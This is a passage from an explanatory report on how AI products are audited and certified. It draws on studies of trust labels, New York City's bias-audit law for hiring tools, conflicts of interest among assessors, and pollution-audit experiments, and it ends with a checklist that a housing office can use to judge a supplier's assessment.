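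Later research suggests that these conditions are uncommon. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a study with 34 interviewees in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack external reporting, measures of success and strong involvement of affected people. Without measures of success, nobody, including the company, can tell whether a repair worked, and outsiders who never see the audit's findings cannot press for repairs.

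### When the assessor also sells the remedy

Assessors who find a fault often know how to fix it, and a client may want to hire them to do so. This gives them a reason to find faults that they can repair. A firm that sells translations might blame the housing tool's form, while one that sells software for correcting bias might blame the model. If the same firm later checks the repair, it also has a reason to approve its own work.

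*Auditing LLMs*, by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, describes auditing as promising partly because an auditor's operational independence contributes to objectivity. But Mökander and Floridi found that the most fruitful moments at AstraZeneca came when auditors and in-house experts discussed how to measure a model's properties. They recommend that auditors collaborate with managers and developers. An auditor who is only allowed to list faults could miss what the developers know about their causes.

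It therefore makes sense to let assessors explain what a repair has to achieve and give examples, as long as they don't earn money from carrying it out. Similarly, since 2002 the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has barred accounting firms from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit.

Assessors can have conflicts of interest even when they are unpaid. Z-Inspection's assessors work unpaid, and after assessing a product that was already on sale, they decided to keep outside vendors off their teams. But in Copenhagen, two people from the emergency service, including the leader of the project behind the tool, co-wrote the assessment. Zicari and colleagues describe the work as a self-assessment by independent experts together with the owner. This gives assessors good access, but someone else should decide whether the owner has carried out the recommendations.

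For the housing tool, the assessors could discuss possible repairs with the maker and recommend one. The maker would then choose who does the work, and a statistician with no stake in the result would run the closing test. A small office may not be able to afford to hire another firm, but it could exchange this work with an office that uses a different tool.

### Whether to publish recommendations

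Publishing an assessment's results puts pressure on the maker and lets other buyers learn from its mistakes. It also gives the maker a reason to refuse the next assessment or hide problems from the assessors. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that owners may withhold information to avoid a bad result. AstraZeneca's results were for internal use, which may have made it easier for staff to admit what they didn't know. However, outsiders can't check what the company did in response.

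The face-analysis companies could not refuse in the same way, because researchers could test their products from outside. Assessors of the housing tool need the maker's cooperation to get access to the files and the model. But the housing office, as the customer, can make publication a condition of the contract, so a maker that refuses loses the sale. No sale depends on a voluntary assessment, so a strict rule on publication there would probably drive away the makers with the most to hide.

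Delaying publication can reduce the conflict. The office could publish the three recommendations 60 days after the maker receives them, together with the maker's reply and the status of each repair. It could leave out security weaknesses and trade secrets, but not the error rates. Everyone should agree on these rules before the assessment starts, when nobody knows whether the results will be embarrassing. But the office should tell applicants about the faults right away, so that families whose forms the tool may have misread can ask a caseworker to check them.

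## Judging whether assessments and certificates work

The housing office can check whether its retrained tool makes fewer mistakes, but it is harder to find out whether the assessment caused any improvement, or whether assessments and certificates make AI products better in general. To answer those questions, researchers need to compare assessed products with similar ones that nobody assessed, and measure what happens to the people affected. Much of the research so far measures easier things, such as whether people trust a labelled product more or whether companies publish the reports a law requires.

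### Whether labels raise trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied how laypeople react to an existing Swiss mark, the Digital Trust Label. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey participant chose one everyday use of AI, such as route planning, and one with higher stakes: medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval. Participants rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated them again as if the AI had earned it:

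| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |

All four increases were statistically significant, and 81% of participants said they would rather use an AI with a label than one without.

The survey's design may exaggerate the label's effect. The same people rated the AI before and after an explanation of the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing a label. The foundation behind the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, though it had no part in the design or analysis.

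A bigger problem is that more trust is good only if the product deserves it. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but users can't learn from the label how often the AI is right. Median trust still rose in every scenario, including medical diagnosis. A clinic's encryption of its data is no reason for a patient to trust its diagnosis more. Some interviewees warned of "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 had expected "fair user interaction" to mean what it means in the label's criteria, compared with 11 for security.

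Other experiments have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally did not change how much participants trusted an AI system, although trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the Swiss survey, in which 49% wanted the government to award such labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Even a thorough certificate may therefore do little to raise ordinary users' trust if they have never heard of the body that issued it.

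Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, also looked at what people do. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance with an online bank. Most were given a robo-advisor, a program that makes investment decisions. The researchers told one group nothing about its quality, told a second that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased, and told a third that a mathematical proof showed it would take their preferences into account. A comparison group was given a certified human adviser. Everyone then decided how much money to hand over.

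The median investment was higher with the proof than without it, but overall the researchers found almost no effect on trust or behaviour. The main exception was how well participants thought they understood their adviser. Their trust changed substantially when they learned afterwards whether the investment had succeeded.

A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than a certificate because it covers every possible input, which no test can do. Participants who hardly reacted to either were not distinguishing strong evidence from weak. Yet people often say they care about certificates. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. They may well be sincere and still pay little attention to a certificate when they decide.

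#### Grades and missing grades

Labels with several levels seem to work better, at least in that people notice the level. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 participants smart fridges and voice assistants with or without a traffic-light label. Participants trusted products with a better level more, were more willing to use them, and put a higher price on them. The products were fictional and came with little other information, so the label probably had more influence than it would in a shop.

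Participants judged products without a label about as favourably as those with a middling one. In a voluntary scheme, a maker that expects a bad grade therefore does better by not applying, because buyers will assume that its product is average. Only makers with fairly good products then have a reason to take part, so the worst grades go unused and buyers are not warned about bad products. A housing office can avoid this by requiring a grade in its tender, or by asking suppliers without one to explain why they have none.

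#### Whether the trust is justified

To find out whether a certificate leads to justified trust, researchers have to vary the quality of the product as well as whether it is certified. One study did this with 644 participants, who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, according to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. Before they started, participants with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it was. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one that did, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

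That is mostly reassuring, since experience corrected the first impression. But participants could see how the system performed, while caseworkers who use the housing tool rarely learn that they have overlooked an urgent family, so experience may never correct their trust. According to the summary, the certificate also helped users of an unreliable system follow its correct advice more often. Good judgement also requires rejecting wrong advice, and a change that makes users better at one can make them worse at the other.

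The housing office could test this cheaply. Suppose it gives the same 100 files to two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers and tells only one group that the tool has a certificate. The tool has ranked 20 of the files too low and the other 80 correctly:

| | Not told about the certificate | Told about the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Low ranks that caseworkers correct | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct ranks that they raise by mistake | 10 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
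| Wrong ranks at the end | 16 | 16 |
| Families still ranked too low | 6 | 12 |

In this invented result, the certificate makes caseworkers trust the tool more and doesn't change the total number of errors, but twice as many families remain too low on the list. An evaluator who surveyed only caseworkers' trust would have concluded that the certificate worked.

None of these experiments include applicants. Applicants can't choose another housing office, so a label that helps consumers choose doesn't directly help them. They benefit only if the certificate changes what the maker builds or what the office buys.

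### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if its tool's ratio is far below 0.8.

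For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not apply to other jobs, such as those in warehouses or restaurants.

The 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides whether the law's description fits its own use, and of 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. If a similar law covered housing, an office could say that the ranking was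 only one factor among several, even if its caseworkers never looked below rank 1,000.

An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, does not use such a tool, or has posted the report somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", and it means nobody can calculate what share of employers comply.

#### Why the published results look so good

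Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those first reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fall below that figure. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Such clients may have been acting rationally. Failing to publish could in theory cost an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Papakonstantinou and colleagues feared that honest firms would hand evidence to plaintiffs. New York's law doesn't protect employers against this, so anyone who reads only the published audits will probably think too well of hiring tools.

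Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (a civil rights organisation) and several universities, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Of the 116 audits they found, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The conflict with the earlier figure is smaller than it seems, because one audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. The collection was also larger and included a second year of audits.

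The audits had more basic faults. The law lets auditors use test data if an employer has too few real cases, and 16% of the reports were based on it. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are about equal across groups, even if the real tool's scores are not. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that says little or nothing about its own hiring.

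Most audits also left people out. In 83% of them, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and auditors don't count these applicants in the ratios. The effect can be large. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, there are 20 applicants of unknown sex:

- If all 20 are women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 120 women, or 33%. The ratio is 0.67.
- If all 20 are women and the tool selected them all, it selected 60 of 120, or 50%. The ratio is 1.

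The reported 0.8 is therefore consistent with a clear disadvantage or none. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants were spread across groups in the same way as the others, the share would fall to 28%, which is still high for reports that employers publish as evidence of fairness.

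One auditor said tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Clients may have kept failed audits private, so a buyer can't tell from the published ones whether the auditor is lenient.

#### Weak enforcement

A regulator could have caught some of these faults. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department has agreed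 to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law. Job candidates rarely know how a tool ranked them, and the students in *Null Compliance* often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Applicants for social housing would probably have even more trouble, especially if the notice was in a language they didn't read well.

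Researchers still don't know whether the law has reduced discrimination. They have no comparable figures from before it took effect, they don't know how many employers use these tools, and they can't see the audits that employers withheld. Some employers may have dropped biased tools because of an audit. One firm told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. That could help or hurt candidates, depending on how the firm's recruiters decide without the tools.

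A better law would require employers to file every audit with the city, including audits of tools they later stop using. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one public place and banning the replacement of old reports with new ones. Researchers could then at least see whether the ratios improve from year to year.

### Whether two assessors agree

If two competent assessors reach different results for the same product, the result a buyer sees depends as much on the assessor as on the product. New York's figures are a rough indication of how serious this problem can be.

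If each of the 17 possible problems concerned a different audit, and one of them was the problem the department found, the two reviews would agree on 16 of the 32 audits, or 50%. With so many audits and so few objections from the department, chance alone would produce about 47% agreement, so Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.06.

This is only a rough illustration, because one audit can have several problems. The two reviews also had different purposes, since the comptroller was looking for things the department had missed. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Two careful teams with the same instructions would presumably agree more often.

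But even clear instructions leave room for different results. New York's rules define the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so no ratio can be higher than 1. Gerchick and colleagues nevertheless found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits. The usual reason was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example whether to ignore very small ones. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a large group and 40% of another large group:

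| Comparison group | Ratio for the small group | Ratio for the group with 50% | Ratio for the group with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small group | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The large group with 50% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last group falls well short of the rule of thumb in one audit and just meets it in the other, although both auditors have the same data and calculate correctly.

A scheme that awards grades should test its assessors before it asks buyers to rely on their grades. The simplest test is to give two teams the same evidence and compare their grades, which shows whether the criteria are clear. Letting each team gather its own evidence is a more demanding test, because the teams may interview different people or test different cases. For grades from A to G, the scheme should use weighted kappa, which counts A against B as a smaller disagreement than A against G.

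Such a test can be small. If two teams rate the 53 indicators of VDE SPEC 90012 for one product and agree on 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With five products, the margin falls to about 5 points, or somewhat more if disagreements cluster in particular products. Five housing offices could share the work. The indicators with the most disagreement would be the first to rewrite.

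Agreement between assessors doesn't prove that they are right, since two teams that rely on the same incomplete application forms will probably make the same mistakes.

### Who applies and who pays

Older kinds of certification have existed long enough for researchers to check whether the certificates were accurate. In a 2011 study of websites, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites were especially keen to apply because they had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly. The seal itself did not make sites worse. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

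The same could happen with AI marks that are cheap and easy to get. It is less likely where the certifier tests the product and sometimes refuses, or where a public buyer requires every supplier to have the certificate. Edelman could judge thousands of websites from outside by how they affected visitors. There is no similar record of how AI products affect people, so nobody can yet repeat the comparison for most AI marks. A certifier could start to show that its scheme works by publishing error rates and complaints for the products it has certified, and the number of applicants it has rejected.

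Money can distort audit results even when the audit is compulsory. *Null Compliance* cites evidence that third-party auditors in pollution control have reported false data, including a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher.

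For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution, which makes the experiment unusually strong evidence that better auditing can reduce harm.

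The incentives in AI auditing are similar. New York requires auditors to be independent, but employers still choose and pay them, and an auditor who reports low ratios may not get next year's contract. However, three differences limit what the experiment can tell us about AI:

- Anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke again. Someone who rechecks a ranking must first decide what a correct rank is.
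- The factories faced a legal limit and possible penalties. New York's law has no limit for impact ratios, so an honest auditor might expose a biased tool without forcing anyone to change it.
- The experiment changed several things at once. It doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements, or the reverse.

Copying the whole arrangement would be sensible for the housing tool. Offices that use the tool could pay into a common fund, which would assign an assessor by lot and pay a fixed fee. A second assessor would recheck perhaps one file in ten. The tool's maker would have no say in the choice of assessor, and an assessor who understated problems would run a real risk of being caught.

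### Trials with companies and the supply of schemes

A government can ask companies to try impact assessments before requiring them. Open Loop, a policy programme that Facebook started, ran such a trial in autumn 2020. Ten European AI companies applied a draft law on impact assessment and an accompanying handbook to their own products. In their 2021 report, the organisers recommended that lawmakers issue detailed practical guidance with any such law.

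A trial like this is good for finding unclear instructions and unrealistic demands. It can't show that assessments protect people, because the participating companies had volunteered and there was no comparison group. Facebook also had an interest in how Europe would regulate AI. The trial is closer to the AstraZeneca study, which showed that a large company could go through an ethics audit, than to the tests of face-analysis software, in which outsiders measured error rates before and after publication.

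In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed the OECD's public catalogue, which listed 938 tools for trustworthy AI in July 2025. The tools ranged from software libraries to checklists and courses, and only 24 were trust or quality marks. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability, and training material was the rarest kind of tool.

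Most of the marks apply once a system is ready for testing or already in use, and fewer cover planning, design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a fault in the data is expensive to repair later. In the housing case, a mark of this kind could reveal that the tool serves one language group badly, but only after the maker had trained it on forms that left out urgent facts. Still, a certificate can reasonably concentrate on the finished product, and early guidance might work better as advice to developers than as a condition for a mark.

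The 24 marks are aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom at policymakers. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use them to police themselves. That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the data, since a strict outside certifier would also write its criteria for the people who have to meet them. It would be more useful to know who awards each mark, how many applicants fail and whether anyone rechecks certified products.

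The analysis also relies on the OECD's own classification and counts the tools that exist without assessing whether they work or whether anyone uses them. A large number of unused fairness checklists would therefore make fairness look well covered.

More certification marks would not help much if there were too few people to check the products. In its 2025 roadmap for the country's AI assurance industry, the UK government identified shortages of skills, agreed standards and access to the information assessors need. These shortages make each other worse. Without a standard, a buyer can't tell a skilled assessor from an unskilled one, and a skilled assessor without access can do little more than read the maker's documents. The roadmap gives the government's judgement and doesn't measure how often assessments go wrong, but New York's audits show what such shortages can lead to.

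### A checklist for someone else's assessment

A housing office that receives an assessment from a supplier can ask the questions below. Each is based on something that went wrong, or could easily have gone wrong, in the cases above.

| Question | Why it matters | What to ask about the housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what the assessment had to cover? | In New York, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them | Did the maker leave out the form or the caseworkers? |
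| Are there other assessments that the maker has not published? | Employers paid for bias audits and then withheld them | Can we have a list of all assessments, signed by the maker? |
| Do the data come from real use of this product? | Some auditors used random scores or pooled data from other employers | How many of the files came from an office like ours? |
| Whom do the results leave out? | Missing applicants could have pushed many ratios below 0.8 | For how many applicants was the home language unknown? |
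| Did someone fix the measures before seeing the results? | Auditors chose different comparison groups for the same kind of ratio | When did the assessors define "too low", and who agreed to it? |
| Has anyone repeated part of the work? | The city found one problem in 32 audits, and the comptroller found at least 17 | Did a second team recheck a sample of files? |
| Who chose and paid the assessor? | Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when factories did neither | Would the assessor have lost money by reporting a bad result? |
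| Does this assessor ever fail a product? | One auditor in New York had no published failures, and TRUSTe gave seals to dubious websites | How many products did the assessor reject last year? |
| Does the certificate cover what people will trust it for? | A label without accuracy figures raised trust in medical AI | Does it say how often urgent families rank too low? |
| Has anyone measured what happened to people afterwards? | Nobody knows whether New York's law has reduced discrimination | Do urgent families in both language groups now get homes sooner? |

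The office shouldn't simply count the good answers, because a single flaw can outweigh them. Scores from a random number generator are worthless, even if the assessor was independent and a second team checked every calculation. An assessor who has never failed a product may just be new. In that case, the office can recheck 50 files itself before deciding how much to rely on the rest.
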